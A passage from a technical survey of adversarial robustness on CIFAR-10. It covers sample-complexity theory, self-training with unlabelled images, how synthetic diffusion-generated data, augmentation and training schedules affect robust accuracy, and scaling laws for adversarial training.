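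Suppose $d$ is 3,072, the size of a CIFAR-10 image, and every entry of $\theta$ is $+1$ or $-1$. Suppose also that $\varepsilon$ is 0.25 and $\sigma$ is $d^{1/4}$, or about 7.4, which is more noise than the 1% theorem allows. Training on one example gives an ordinary accuracy of about 84%. The weights should have size 1, but noise raises their average size to 6.0. The attacker can therefore subtract 0.25 × 6.0 = 1.5 per entry from a signal of 1, and robust accuracy is about 31%, worse than always giving the same answer. With seven examples, the average size falls to 2.4, the attacker can subtract only 0.6, and robust accuracy reaches 84%.

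Reaching the same accuracy under attack therefore takes seven times as many examples, and this multiple grows with the dimension of the input. It is 26 for inputs with 150,528 entries, the size of a 224 by 224 pixel colour image, and 57 for inputs with a million entries. In both cases, one example still gives 84% ordinary accuracy.

Schmidt and colleagues prove the general pattern. For $\varepsilon$ between $\frac14 d^{-1/4}$ and $\frac14$, a number of examples proportional to $\varepsilon^2\sqrt d$ is enough for a robust error of at most 1%. (For weaker attacks, one example is enough.) They also prove that no method can do much better. If

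$$n \le c\,\frac{\varepsilon^2\sqrt d}{\log d}$$

for a certain constant $c$, the expected robust error of any learning algorithm is at least $\frac12(1-\frac1d)$, which is practically a coin toss.

The proof uses the best estimate of $\theta$ that anyone could make from $n$ noisy examples. When $n$ is small, this estimate has small entries. If they are all below $\varepsilon$ in magnitude, the attacker can subtract the whole estimate from images of one class and add it to images of the other. The two classes are then indistinguishable to anyone who has only those $n$ examples, so the same perturbation works against every classifier trained on them, whatever its architecture.

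### When structure replaces data

The result depends heavily on what the images are like. In a second model by Schmidt and colleagues, every entry of an image is exactly $+1$ or $-1$ and agrees with the class pattern slightly more than half the time. One example is again enough for ordinary accuracy, and a linear classifier again needs on the order of $\sqrt d$ examples, up to a logarithmic factor, to resist attacks close to the largest it can withstand. But a classifier that first rounds every entry to $+1$ or $-1$ undoes any attack with $\varepsilon$ below 1 and needs only one example.

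Schmidt and colleagues tested a similar thresholding layer on real images. The layer greatly reduced the number of images needed for robust accuracy on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits that are nearly black and white, but made no significant difference on CIFAR-10.

Rounding is an architectural defence, and here it replaces additional data. For weak enough attacks, a linear classifier also becomes robust once it has enough examples, and rounding then adds little. In the notation used above for leaderboard rows, the architecture effect $A$ is large and the interaction $I$ is negative.

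### Unlabelled images

Carmon, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019), in *Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness*, showed that nearly all the additional examples in the Gaussian model can do without labels. They rescale the noise so that $n_0$ labelled examples, instead of one, give reasonable ordinary accuracy. With labels throughout, $4\varepsilon^2\sqrt{d/n_0}$ times as many are enough for a robust error of at most 0.1%, provided that the dimension is high enough. Their alternative is self-training:

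1. Average the $n_0$ labelled examples to get a first classifier. It may be wrong on as many as a third of new images and has no useful robustness.
2. Let this classifier label a large number $\tilde n$ of unlabelled images.
3. Discard the first classifier and average the newly labelled images in the same way.

This works despite the wrong labels. Write $\tilde y_i$ for the guessed label of image $i$ and $y_i$ for the true one. The final weights are

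$$w = \Big(\frac1{\tilde n}\sum_i \tilde y_i y_i\Big)\theta + \frac{\sigma}{\tilde n}\sum_i \tilde y_i g_i .$$

A correct label adds one copy of $\theta$ to the sum and a wrong label subtracts one, so if two thirds of the labels are correct, a third of $\theta$ remains after averaging. The classifier uses only the sign of its score, so shrinking all the weights by the same factor doesn't change its predictions. The noise shrinks as $\tilde n$ grows, and $w$ ends up pointing in almost the same direction as $\theta$.

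Carmon and colleagues prove that $n_0$ labelled images and $288\varepsilon^2\sqrt{d/n_0}$ times as many unlabelled ones are enough for the same 0.1% error. Their guarantee requires 72 times as many images as the fully labelled one, whatever the dimension $d$.

Two other groups reached similar conclusions at about the same time. *Are Labels Required for Improving Adversarial Robustness?* (2019) has a closely related theorem for the Gaussian model. Zhai, Cai and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Just Requires More Unlabeled Data*, give a more general reason. They split robust error into a part for ordinary accuracy and a part for stability, meaning whether an attack changes the prediction. Measuring stability on an image doesn't require its label.

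Unsuitable images make self-training less efficient. Carmon and colleagues also study a case where only a fraction $\alpha$ of the unlabelled images contain signal and the rest are noise. The number of useful images required grows by a factor of $1/\alpha$. If half the images are useless, self-training needs twice as many useful images, and so four times as many images in total.

### Conditions for synthetic images

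The unlabelled images in these theorems are new draws from the true distribution, and synthetic images are not. Gowal and colleagues (2021) therefore asked when training on a generator's output would give as robust a classifier as training on the true distribution. They state four conditions:

1. The ordinary classifier that supplies the labels is correct on every realistic image.
2. The generator's distribution is the same as the true one.
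3. The generator never produces an image that lies within the attack limit of a realistic image and that the labelling classifier gets wrong.
4. The generator has some chance, however small, of producing images in every region of the set of realistic images.

For a network of limited capacity, the first two conditions are sufficient, because with perfect labels and a perfect generator the two training problems are identical. Gowal and colleagues take a more useful, approximate version of this result from earlier work. Under mild assumptions, the closer the generator's distribution is to the true one, the smaller the possible loss of robustness.

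If a network has unlimited capacity, conditions 3 and 4 can replace condition 2. Such a network can fit every generated image and its surroundings perfectly, since condition 3 rules out conflicting labels. Condition 4 ensures that a perfect fit includes all realistic images, even those the generator very rarely produces. A smaller network cannot fit everything, so unrealistic images use up capacity it needs for realistic ones. The theory predicts that large networks tolerate poor generators better than small ones.

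These conditions are sufficient but not necessary, and real training violates them because the labelling classifier makes some mistakes. Gowal and colleagues also use the unlimited-capacity result to explain why blurry images from a Gaussian fit slightly improved robust accuracy in one of their experiments. Strictly, condition 4 fails there because they compressed each photograph to 200 numbers before fitting the Gaussians, so the samples occupy a 200-dimensional slice of a 3,072-dimensional space and miss most regions. The result therefore suggests why poor images might help, but does not prove that they should.

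### How far robustness carries over to real images

A classifier may also be robust on synthetic images and less so on real ones. Sehwag, Mahloujifar and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Learning Meets Generative Models*, bound this difference. They define the average robustness $\mathrm{Rob}(h,D)$ of a classifier $h$ as the average distance from an image in the distribution $D$ to the nearest point that $h$ misclassifies. Robustness on real images is then at least the robustness on the synthetic training set minus two penalties. One is the usual loss in going from training images to new images of the same kind. The other is for the shift from the synthetic distribution $\tilde D$ to the real one, and for this they prove

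$$\big|\mathrm{Rob}(h,\tilde D) - \mathrm{Rob}(h,D)\big| \le W(D,\tilde D).$$

Here $W$ is the conditional Wasserstein distance, which is the smallest average distance between partners when real images are paired with synthetic images of the same class, averaged over the classes. The bound follows from the triangle inequality. If a synthetic image is a distance $r$ from an error, and a real image is a distance $s$ from the synthetic image, then the real image is at most $r+s$ from the same error. The bound holds for every classifier, as long as each class is equally common in both distributions.

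Benchmark tables, however, report robust accuracy at a fixed perturbation size, which can rank classifiers differently from average robustness. Suppose one classifier gets half its images wrong without any attack and has a margin of 20/255 on the rest. Its average robustness is 10/255, and its robust accuracy at 8/255 is 50%. A second classifier with a margin of 9/255 on every image has a lower average robustness but a robust accuracy of 100%.

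The distance $W$ is also hard to estimate from samples. Sehwag and colleagues propose a substitute, ARC, based on how well a classifier can distinguish real from synthetic images when an attacker can alter both. They prove that $W$ is at least four times ARC. A large ARC therefore shows that the distributions are far apart, but a small one does not guarantee that they are close.

The true distribution is also not always the best one to imitate. *Improving Adversarial Robustness Through the Contrastive-Guided Diffusion Process* (Ouyang, Xie and Cheng, 2023) uses the Gaussian model to compare synthetic distributions with different class means. The best mean for robust accuracy is a positive multiple of $\theta - \varepsilon\mathbf 1$, where $\mathbf 1$ is a vector of ones, and larger multiples are better. When the entries of $\theta$ exceed $\varepsilon$, the subtraction reduces each feature's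 mean by the amount an attacker could remove. A generator can thus improve robustness by producing images that are less faithful to the data, which is another reason to distrust FID as a measure of usefulness.

### Can a generator add information?

An obvious objection to all this is that a generator trained on 50,000 photographs cannot know anything about the world that is not already in them. As a statement about information, this is correct. Let $S$ be the real training images, $G$ the synthetic ones and $\theta$ the unknown facts about the true distribution. The generator computes $G$ from $S$ and random numbers, so the mutual information satisfies

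$$I(\theta; S, G) = I(\theta; S).$$

The lower bound of Schmidt and colleagues leads to the same conclusion, because it covers every procedure that turns $n$ examples into a classifier, including one that trains a generator along the way. In the worked example above, suppose we estimate $\theta$ from one real example and build a generator around that estimate. The average of a million generated images is almost exactly the original estimate, so robust accuracy stays at 31%.

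Suppose that $\theta$ is constant within blocks of 16 entries, much as neighbouring pixels often have similar colours. A generator built on this assumption would average its estimate of $\theta$ over each block, which reduces noise as much as having 16 real examples instead of one. With only one real example, a classifier trained on enough of the generator's images reaches a robust accuracy of about 98%. The improvement comes entirely from the designer's assumption. If the assumption were false, the same generator could make the classifier less robust.

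The designer could instead build the assumption into the classifier by forcing the 16 weights in each block to be equal. That classifier also reaches 98%, without any synthetic images. It would tie with an ordinary classifier trained on synthetic images and beat one trained without them by 67 points. Both comparisons are accurate, but only the second measures the effect of the change in architecture.

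Xing, Song and Cheng (2022), in *Why Do Artificially Generated Data Help Adversarial Robustness?*, make a similar argument with more realistic statistics. They accept that generated images "introduce no more information beyond the original labeled data" and ask why they help nonetheless. Part of the answer is that robust training needs to know more about the inputs. In linear regression with Gaussian inputs of covariance $\Sigma$, let $\theta_0$ be the best ordinary model. The best robust model under an ℓ2 attack is

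$$\theta_\varepsilon = (I + \lambda_\varepsilon\Sigma^{-1})^{-1}\theta_0,$$

where $\lambda_\varepsilon$ is a positive number that depends on the attack. The ordinary model does not depend on $\Sigma$, but the robust one does, so a better estimate of how the inputs vary can improve it.

A generator can supply that estimate. Xing and colleagues consider inputs in which the correlations between entries fall towards zero with distance. One can use this structure to estimate $\Sigma$ much more accurately than with the sample covariance. Standard adversarial training has no obvious way to use this knowledge, but one can build a generator from the better estimate and train on its samples. In their analysis, the error from the generator is then negligible compared with the error from imperfect labels.

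The assumptions in a diffusion model are much harder to write down. They come from its network structure, its training objective and many design choices, some of which researchers made after seeing results on CIFAR-10 itself. The information identity also does not account for computation. A generator may help a classifier use information that was already in the photographs but that ordinary adversarial training on 50,000 images fails to extract. The theory does not determine how much of the benefit comes from this help and how much from the model's assumptions.

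The label "no extra data" is accurate for a model whose generator saw only the benchmark's photographs. But the model still had advantages over one trained directly on those photographs, because it also drew on the generator's assumptions and the computing power used to generate millions of images. A researcher who wants to know what an architecture contributes therefore has to hold the generator fixed too.

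### From the models to real networks

The Gaussian model is best read as showing how data requirements can grow, because its constants are of little use at the size of CIFAR-10. In Carmon and colleagues' version, the lower bound for the worked example is $\varepsilon^2\sqrt d/(8\log d)$, or about 0.05 examples, which is too small to rule out any training set size. The dimension would have to be nearly four million before the bound ruled out learning from one example.

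Schmidt and colleagues also note that real photographs may be less noisy than their theoretical model, and that convolutional networks already have some suitable assumptions built in. Their experiments still fit the idea that robust training needs more data. On a dataset of house numbers with more than 600,000 training images, ordinary accuracy stopped improving well before robust accuracy did as training images were added.

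Chen, Min and colleagues (2020) proved in *More Data Can Expand the Generalization Gap* that, for Gaussian and binary models, more training data can widen the gap between robust and ordinary classifiers on unaltered images. *The Curious Case of Adversarially Robust Models* (2020) describes cases where more data lowers a robust model's accuracy on unaltered images. Both results concern accuracy on unaltered images, so they do not contradict the theorems about robust accuracy.

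Recent theory is closer to how people train networks in practice. *Provably Improving Generalization of Few-Shot Models with Synthetic Data* (2025) bounds the error of a model trained on a mixture of real and synthetic examples. The bound improves when the synthetic examples lie close to real ones and the model's predictions change little near both kinds of example. *When Does Training on Synthetic Data Provably Work?* (2026) describes several other bounds, including one that gives an optimal ratio of synthetic to real examples.

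Xing and colleagues' theorem covers only linear and logistic models, and its general form assumes that the generator is independent of the real training set. On the leaderboard, the generator and the classifier normally learn from the same real images. *Generative Data Augmentation Without External Data* (2026) covers this case. Its bound requires uniform stability, which means that replacing one training example can change the loss on any image only slightly. Robust overfitting suggests that adversarial training may not meet this condition, since large networks fit particular images very closely.

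None of these results predicts how many points a WideResNet-28-10 would gain from a million synthetic images, or whether a better architecture would keep its lead. Both depend on the network, the generator and the training schedule together, so researchers have to measure them.

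## Experiments that change the training data and keep the network

The largest gains in robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 have come from experiments that kept a standard network and changed its training images. Researchers first added real photographs from outside the benchmark, then returned to hand-designed augmentation, and since 2021 have mostly added synthetic images. Many of these experiments also changed the training schedule, so the reported gains do not come from the data alone.

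### Outside data

In 2019 Carmon and colleagues tried self-training on real networks. They used an image classifier to find 500,000 pictures resembling CIFAR-10 in 80 Million Tiny Images, labelled them with an ordinary classifier, and trained a network on the old and new images using the TRADES loss. The network classified 62.5% of test images correctly under their strongest attack, compared with 55.4% for the original TRADES model. Accuracy on unaltered images also rose, from 84.9% to 89.7%. Sehwag and colleagues report that the two models score 59.53% and 53.1% under AutoAttack, which was developed later, so most of the gap remains.

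Extra images alone do not make a network robust. A network trained with the same 500,000 images but without adversarial training reached 96.4% accuracy on unaltered images and zero robust accuracy. Carmon and colleagues also tested whether the images or their labels mattered, using SVHN, a dataset of house numbers with 531,000 extra labelled training images. When they replaced the extra labels with a classifier's predictions, robust accuracy still rose by 4 to 10 points across their tests. Restoring the true labels added at most one point.

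In 2020, Gowal and colleagues trained a WideResNet-70-16 that scored 57.14% without outside images and 65.87% with them. In *Fixing Data Augmentation to Improve Adversarial Robustness* (2021), Rebuffi, Gowal and colleagues repeated the experiment with two networks. Adding outside images raised WideResNet-28-10 from 54.44% to 63.05% and WideResNet-70-16 from 57.17% to 65.88%. In the notation used above for leaderboard rows, the architecture effect $A$ is 2.73 points, the data effect $D$ is 8.61 and the interaction $I$ is 0.10. The outside images improved the score about three times as much as switching to the larger network, which has seven times the parameters, and the larger network stayed ahead with either training set. The runs with outside images lasted 800 epochs and the others 400, so $D$ again includes some effect of the schedule.

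Part of the benefit comes from avoiding robust overfitting. *Data Augmentation Can Improve Robustness* (2021), a later version of half of the same work, shows that the usual decline in robust accuracy after the learning rate drops disappears once training includes the 500,000 outside images. But when Rice and colleagues tried such images earlier, robust accuracy on the test set varied wildly even late in training, although the best epochs did beat early stopping.

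### Hand-designed augmentation

The standard augmentation for CIFAR-10 pads each image, crops it back to its original size at a random position and often flips it. Stronger methods include cutout, which blanks out a patch, mixup, which blends two images and their labels, and CutMix, which pastes a rectangle from one image into another. All of them help ordinary classifiers. Rice and colleagues tried cutout and mixup in adversarial training and found that they only slowed robust overfitting, and two other groups got no better results.

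Rebuffi and colleagues got these methods to work by adding weight averaging. The trainer keeps a second copy of the weights, $\theta'$, and after every update moves it slightly towards the current weights $\theta$:

$$\theta' \leftarrow \tau\theta' + (1-\tau)\theta.$$

They test the averaged copy. With $\tau = 0.999$ it mostly reflects the last thousand updates, or about ten epochs at their batch size of 512.

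They hypothesised that averaging helps most when the successive versions of a network are about equally robust. With plain crops, robust accuracy falls after the learning rate drops, so the average includes worse and worse versions. CutMix reaches about the same peak as plain crops but stays there, so the average combines many good versions. Cutout also reaches that peak but does not prevent the decline. Consistent with this hypothesis, averaging raised robust accuracy by 3.14 points with CutMix and 2.05 with cutout.

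Ten training runs of WideResNet-28-10 with each method gave 54.44% for plain crops and 57.50% for CutMix, both with averaging. Mixup gained only 0.91 points over plain crops. AutoAugment and the related RandAugment, which their designers tuned for ordinary accuracy, lowered robust accuracy. CutMix helped networks of every size, provided that they had no outside data:

| Network | Plain crops | CutMix | Plain crops, outside data | CutMix, outside data |
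|---|---|---|---|---|
| WideResNet-28-10 | 54.44% | 57.50% | 63.05% | 62.06% |
| WideResNet-34-10 | 55.13% | 58.09% | not reported | not reported |
| WideResNet-34-20 | 55.69% | 59.25% | not reported | not reported |
| WideResNet-70-16 | 57.17% | 60.07% | 65.88% | 66.56% |

These scores come from a slightly different set of attacks, whose results on CIFAR-10 agree with AutoAttack's to within about 0.1 points. The smallest network trained with CutMix scores slightly higher than the largest one trained with plain crops. Neither was trained on synthetic images, and RobustBench would list both as using no extra data. A table restricted to models trained only on CIFAR-10 can therefore still rank a network above a better one seven times its size.

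Rebuffi and colleagues then added one million synthetic images from a diffusion model. With these images, WideResNet-28-10 scored 60.73% with or without CutMix, while CutMix raised WideResNet-70-16 from 63.58% to 64.20%. They suggest that a small network lacks the capacity to benefit at once from the variety that CutMix and the synthetic images each add.

*Data Augmentation Alone Can Improve Adversarial Training* (Li and Spratling, 2023) introduced IDBH, a hand-designed augmentation scheme for adversarial training. Wang and colleagues describe it as better than all the methods above when a network has no added data. When they tested it on a WideResNet-28-10 with one million synthetic images, plain crops and flips scored highest at 63.35%, followed by Cutout (63.30%), IDBH (63.24%), RandAugment (63.12%), AutoAugment (62.86%) and CutMix (62.81%).

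Repeated runs with plain crops and flips differed by about 0.12 points, so cutout and IDBH perform about as well as crops and flips, while CutMix and AutoAugment probably do slight harm. Wang and colleagues say that this contradicts earlier research. The conflict is limited, because CutMix had not helped a WideResNet-28-10 with synthetic images in the earlier experiments either. It had helped WideResNet-70-16, but Wang and colleagues did not repeat that test. Both studies find that the gains from augmentation and synthetic images are not additive. CutMix adds three points to WideResNet-28-10 when it trains on CIFAR-10 alone and nothing once it has a million synthetic images, so a table of models trained without synthetic images is a poor guide to which augmentation the leading models should use.

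### Comparing generators

Gowal and colleagues first tried a deliberately crude generator. They fitted a Gaussian distribution to the photographs of each class and sampled 100,000 very blurry images per class. When these made up a fifth of each batch, a WideResNet-28-10 gained 0.93 points of robust accuracy, about as much as TRADES or weight averaging contributes. The gain is less than twice the typical difference between two runs without synthetic images, but pure chance is an unlikely explanation because any share of blurry images between 10% and 50% gave some improvement. Larger shares reduced robust accuracy.

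They then compared a million images from each of four proper generators, all trained only on the CIFAR-10 training set. VDVAE is a variational autoencoder, BigGAN and StyleGAN2 are generative adversarial networks, and DDPM is the diffusion model that most work that year used.

| Source of the added images | FID | Closest to another image from the same source | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 54.44% |
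| Gaussian | 117.62 | 99.65% | 55.37% |
| VDVAE | 26.44 | 75.89% | 55.51% |
| BigGAN | 13.78 | 70.22% | 55.99% |
| StyleGAN2 | 2.57 | 44.65% | 58.17% |
| DDPM | 3.15 | 41.54% | 60.73% |

The third column comes from a test of variety. For each of 10,000 generated images, Gowal and colleagues found the most similar image, by Inception features, among equal numbers of training, test and generated images. With a perfect generator, the nearest neighbour would come from each group a third of the time. A much higher share from the generated group means that the generated images resemble each other more than they resemble photographs. Unlike FID, this share ranks the five sources in order of usefulness.

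Results with real photographs also show the limits of FID as a predictor of robustness. The images from 80 Million Tiny Images have an FID of 2.80, slightly worse than StyleGAN2's, but the same network reached 63.05% robust accuracy when trained with half a million of them.

The harm from generated images that are too alike is clearest when a network trains only on them. A WideResNet-28-10 trained only on a million BigGAN images had a robust accuracy of 43.34% on the CIFAR-10 test set and scored 51.61 points higher on new BigGAN images, because it had learned to resist attacks on an easier set of images. With a million DDPM images, the gap was 5.74 points and robust accuracy on the test set was 58.43%, compared with 54.44% from training on the 50,000 real photographs.

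Sehwag and colleagues ran a similar test with a ResNet-18 and seven generators. A million DDPM images gave 53.1%, compared with 48.7% for the real training set. The other six generators, all generative adversarial networks, gave between 32.4% and 45.0%. The generator with the worst FID, 12.96, produced the third most useful images, and one with an FID of 4.61 produced the least useful. Their own measure, ARC, ranked all seven correctly, though seven generators on one dataset is a small test.

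The two groups got opposite results with StyleGAN. Gowal and colleagues found that its images raised robust accuracy by 3.73 points, while Sehwag and colleagues found that they lowered the robust accuracy of a WideResNet-34-10 from 53.1% to 52.5%. Differences in the networks and the versions of the generator may explain some of this. Another likely reason is the proportion of synthetic images, since using too many can make a generator look useless. Gowal and colleagues tuned the mixture of real and synthetic images for each generator and found that the best mixture varied, whereas Sehwag and colleagues report such a search only for DDPM images.

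Synthetic images can improve robustness even when many of their labels are wrong. Gowal and colleagues labelled the DDPM images with a less accurate classifier, which is right only 74.47% of the time. WideResNet-28-10 still reached 58.15% robust accuracy and WideResNet-70-16 reached 59.83%, both higher than without synthetic images. The worse labels lowered the larger network's accuracy by 3.75 points and the smaller network's by 2.58, so the larger network's lead shrank by 1.17 points.

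A more extreme experiment shows that the gap between networks can depend as much on the quality of the training images as on the architecture. Gowal and colleagues treated BigGAN's output as the real data and tested on unseen BigGAN images. When 99% of the training images were Gaussian blurs and 1% came from BigGAN, WideResNet-70-16 was 17.37 points ahead of ResNet-18. When all the training images came from BigGAN, every network they tried had a robust accuracy close to 100%, and network size hardly mattered.

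### A small network with synthetic images against a large one without

Sehwag and colleagues combine equal numbers of real and DDPM images in each batch, which doubles the training time. Adding ten million synthetic images raised robust accuracy from 48.7% to 55.7% for ResNet-18 and from 53.1% to 60.6% for WideResNet-34-10. They point out that the ResNet-18 beat a WideResNet-34-20 trained without synthetic images, which reached 53.4% and has 16 times as many parameters. They conclude that synthetic images improve robustness as much as a tenfold increase in network size.

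This depends on how well the large network was trained. The 53.4% comes from the model Rice and colleagues published in 2020. Rebuffi and colleagues later got 55.69% from the same architecture with plain crops and weight averaging, which ties with the ResNet-18. With CutMix they got 59.25%, more than three points above the ResNet-18. The 7.5-point gain for WideResNet-34-10 would likewise shrink to about 5.5 points if measured against the 55.13% that Rebuffi and colleagues reached with that network. Synthetic images clearly help, but part of the apparent gain comes from comparing a new training recipe with an old one.

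Certified defences also benefit from extra training images. Sehwag and colleagues used randomised smoothing, which adds random noise to an image to prove that small ℓ2 perturbations cannot change its classification. The share of test images classified correctly with such a proof was 58.6% without extra training images, 63.8% with 500,000 outside photographs and 66.2% with ten million synthetic images.

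### A better diffusion model

By 2021, a million DDPM images had brought WideResNet-28-10 to 60.73% robust accuracy, more than two points below the result with half a million photographs from outside the training set. Gowal and colleagues closed that gap by training the same network for 2,000 epochs with 100 million DDPM images, reaching 63.38%.

Wang and colleagues switched to EDM and got almost exactly the same result, 63.35%, from one million images and 400 epochs. On CIFAR-100, WideResNet-28-10 reached 35.65% and WideResNet-70-16 reached 38.69% with a million EDM images. Rebuffi and colleagues had reached 32.06% and 34.64% with a million DDPM images, CutMix and twice as many epochs.

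To test whether image quality was responsible, Wang and colleagues varied the number of denoising steps EDM takes to produce an image. They kept everything else about the training of a WideResNet-28-10 the same.

| Denoising steps | Class-conditional: FID | Robust accuracy | Unconditional: FID | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 35.54 | 57.78% | 37.78 | 57.19% |
| 10 | 2.48 | 62.81% | 2.64 | 61.92% |
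| 20 | 1.82 | 63.35% | 1.96 | 62.45% |
| 40 | 1.88 | 63.03% | 2.01 | 62.24% |

Within each version of the generator, a lower FID goes with higher robust accuracy, and Wang and colleagues conclude that better images make more robust classifiers. The same pattern appeared with an older diffusion model, where improving the sampling method lowered the FID from 10.06 to 2.98 and raised robust accuracy from 60.53% to 61.46%.

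The rule does not hold across the two versions. The class-conditional images made in 10 steps have a worse FID than the unconditional ones made in 20, but training on them gives a more robust classifier. This is probably because of the labels, since a classifier labels the unconditional images and sometimes gets them wrong. FID is therefore unreliable for choosing between generators, though it is a reasonable way to tune a single one.

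These experiments require a lot of computation. Generating five million EDM images takes almost 11 hours on four A100 processors. Wang and colleagues' best WideResNet-28-10, which reached 67.31%, trained for 2,400 epochs at 3.45 minutes each, or nearly six days on the same hardware. Their WideResNet-70-16, which reached 70.69%, took about two weeks on eight processors.

### How much two runs differ by chance

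Because adversarial training costs so much, most published scores come from a single run or from the better of two. Three sets of repeated runs of WideResNet-28-10 on CIFAR-10 give an idea of the chance variation:

| Training data | Runs | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, plain crops (Rebuffi and colleagues) | 10 | 54.44 ± 0.39% |
| CIFAR-10, CutMix (Rebuffi and colleagues) | 10 | 57.50 ± 0.24% |
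| One million synthetic images (Wang and colleagues) | 5 | 63.35 ± 0.12% |

If the spreads are standard deviations, the difference between two single runs must be about 1.1 points without synthetic images, or 0.33 points with them, to be significant at the 5% level. The smaller spread with synthetic images makes sense, since a model that does not overfit depends less on exactly when training stops.

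The ninth and tenth models on RobustBench differ in their loss function and are 0.42 points apart. That gap looks more like a real effect against a standard deviation of 0.12 than it did against a spread of 0.39. But a standard deviation estimated from five runs is imprecise, and the true value could be anywhere from about 0.07 to 0.34.

Small differences in set-up can affect scores more than chance does. Wang and colleagues report two different scores, 64.05% in one place and 65.21% in another, for a WideResNet-28-10 trained with five million synthetic images, a batch size of 512 and 400 epochs. The gap is nearly ten times the spread between runs, and the description of the experiments does not explain it. Comparisons within one of their tables are safer than comparisons between tables, and comparisons between papers need even more caution.

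### Separating the effect of data from that of the schedule

Wang and colleagues trained WideResNet-28-10 with different numbers of synthetic images, always for 400 epochs with a batch size of 512. The second column below gives the robust accuracy of the checkpoint selected by early stopping, and the third gives that of the final network.

| Synthetic images | Selected checkpoint | End of training | Selected epoch |
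|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54.37% | 45.29% | 91 |
| 50,000 | 55.71% | 48.85% | 171 |
| 100,000 | 58.85% | 53.42% | 274 |
| 200,000 | 59.91% | 59.11% | 365 |
| 500,000 | 62.76% | 62.77% | 395 |
| 1 million | 63.35% | 63.50% | 394 |
| 5 million | 64.05% | 64.05% | 395 |
| 20 million | 64.27% | 64.16% | 399 |
| 50 million | 64.53% | 64.51% | 395 |

The first million images add 8.98 points and the next 49 million add 1.18. Robust overfitting disappears by 500,000 images, and the gains after that are small. Wang and colleagues attribute these small gains to the network's limited capacity.

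A simpler explanation is the training schedule. Each epoch draws 35,000 synthetic images, so 400 epochs draw 14 million. The runs with 20 and 50 million images available therefore cannot use them all, and the network in the larger run is never trained on most of its images. The 0.26-point difference between the two runs could easily be chance.

In a second experiment, Wang and colleagues varied the length of training, with a batch size of 2,048 and a slightly higher share of synthetic images. The scores are again those of the checkpoints that early stopping selects:

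| Epochs | No synthetic images | 20 million synthetic images |
|---|---|---|
| 400 | 54.57% | 63.69% |
| 800 | 53.13% | 65.66% |
| 1,200 | not reported | 66.31% |
| 1,600 | not reported | 67.14% |
| 2,000 | not reported | 67.22% |
| 2,400 | not reported | 67.31% |

The first two rows contain all four combinations of data and schedule, so one can separate the effects in the same way as for data and architecture. Let $d=1$ stand for 20 million synthetic images and $s=1$ for 800 epochs instead of 400. Then

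$$R(d,s) = 54.57 + 9.12\,d - 1.44\,s + 3.41\,ds.$$

Synthetic images add 9.12 points on the short schedule. Doubling the epochs lowers the result by 1.44 points without synthetic images and raises it by 1.97 points (the sum of the last two coefficients) with them. If the spreads in the previous table apply here, the standard deviation of the interaction is about 0.6 points, so the observed interaction of 3.41 points is much too large to attribute to chance.

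In the right-hand column, training for 2,400 epochs instead of 400 raises the score by 3.62 points. At 400 epochs, adding the synthetic images already gives a 9.12-point advantage over the best model without them, so the total advantage is 12.74 points. The 3.62-point gain depends on both the data and the schedule, because a network without the images cannot obtain it by training longer.

The number of images also matters more when training lasts longer. With 400 epochs and the small batch, going from 5 to 20 million images added 0.22 points. With 1,600 epochs and the large batch, the same increase added 0.80 points, from 66.34% to 67.14%, and going from 20 to 50 million added only another 0.03. Someone who tested large image sets only on a short schedule would see almost no benefit from them.

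One cannot combine the two experiments directly because they differ in batch size and in the mixture of images. With 20 million images and 400 epochs, training with the small batch gave 64.27% and training with the large batch gave 63.69%. But in a separate test with five million images, Wang and colleagues found that the large batch did 0.29 points better, so the effect of batch size remains unclear.

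Longer training can also reduce the benefit of synthetic images. Gowal and colleagues trained a ResNet-152 on ImageNet with an attack limit of 4/255 and five million added DDPM images. The images raised robust accuracy by 2.27 points with 100 epochs of training, from 40.04% to 42.31%, but by only 0.86 points with 200 epochs, from 44.44% to 45.30%. ImageNet has over a million training photographs, so the network without synthetic images was probably still improving when the shorter run ended, whereas on CIFAR-10 a network trained without them starts to overfit before epoch 100.

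Using the same data is therefore not enough to make a comparison of architectures fair. Two WideResNet-28-10s, both trained with 20 million images from the same generator, end up 3.62 points apart if one trains for 400 epochs and the other for 2,400. Replacing WideResNet-28-10 with WideResNet-70-16 gains only 2.19 points, from 63.35% to 65.54%, when each trains with a million images for 400 epochs. A new architecture could thus seem to help more than a sevenfold increase in size merely because its designers trained it for longer. Training every network for the same number of epochs would also be unfair, because a schedule that suits a network with 20 million synthetic images makes one without them worse. A fair test has to match both data and schedule, and it should check that more training would not change which network performs better.

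## Scaling laws for data, model size and computing budget

Checking a new architecture against a scaling law takes less computing than retraining every competitor with the same data and schedule. A scaling law is a formula, fitted to the results of many training runs, that predicts how well a network will do from its size and the amount of data it trains on. The designer of a new network can use the formula for a standard network to estimate what the standard one would have scored with the same images and computing budget. The designer can then compare the new network with predicted scores across a range of sizes and amounts of data, instead of with a single leaderboard entry.

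Developers of large language models use scaling laws to divide a computing budget between network size and training text. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) fitted similar formulas to adversarial training on CIFAR-10 and added terms for synthetic image quality.

### Fitting the formula

The 238 training runs mostly used WideResNets of eight sizes, from 6 million to 316 million parameters. The images came from seven sources. Five sources used the diffusion model EDM with 5, 6, 7, 10 or 20 denoising steps, which gave FIDs from 35.54 down to 1.82. The other two used PFGM++ (FID 1.76) and DG (FID 1.65). Each network trained on between 5 million and 100 million images, or at most 30 million for three of the sources.

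These runs used only synthetic training images, and the networks saw nearly every image only once. The number of images therefore also determines the length of training, so there is no need to separate their effects. Other settings followed the recipe of Wang and colleagues.

The main formula, slightly rearranged, is

$$L(N,D,F) = \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B\,(1+F)^{\zeta}}{D^{\beta}} + E\,(1+F)^{\epsilon}.$$

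- $L$ is the loss on the test set, a mixture of the losses on unaltered and attacked images.
- $N$ is the number of parameters, $D$ the number of training images and $F$ their FID.
- $A$ and $\alpha$ determine how much loss comes from the network being too small, and how quickly this falls as it grows. $B$ and $\beta$ do the same for having too few images.
- $E$ is the loss that would remain with an infinitely large network and unlimited perfect images.
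- $\zeta$ and $\epsilon$ adjust the last two terms for image quality.

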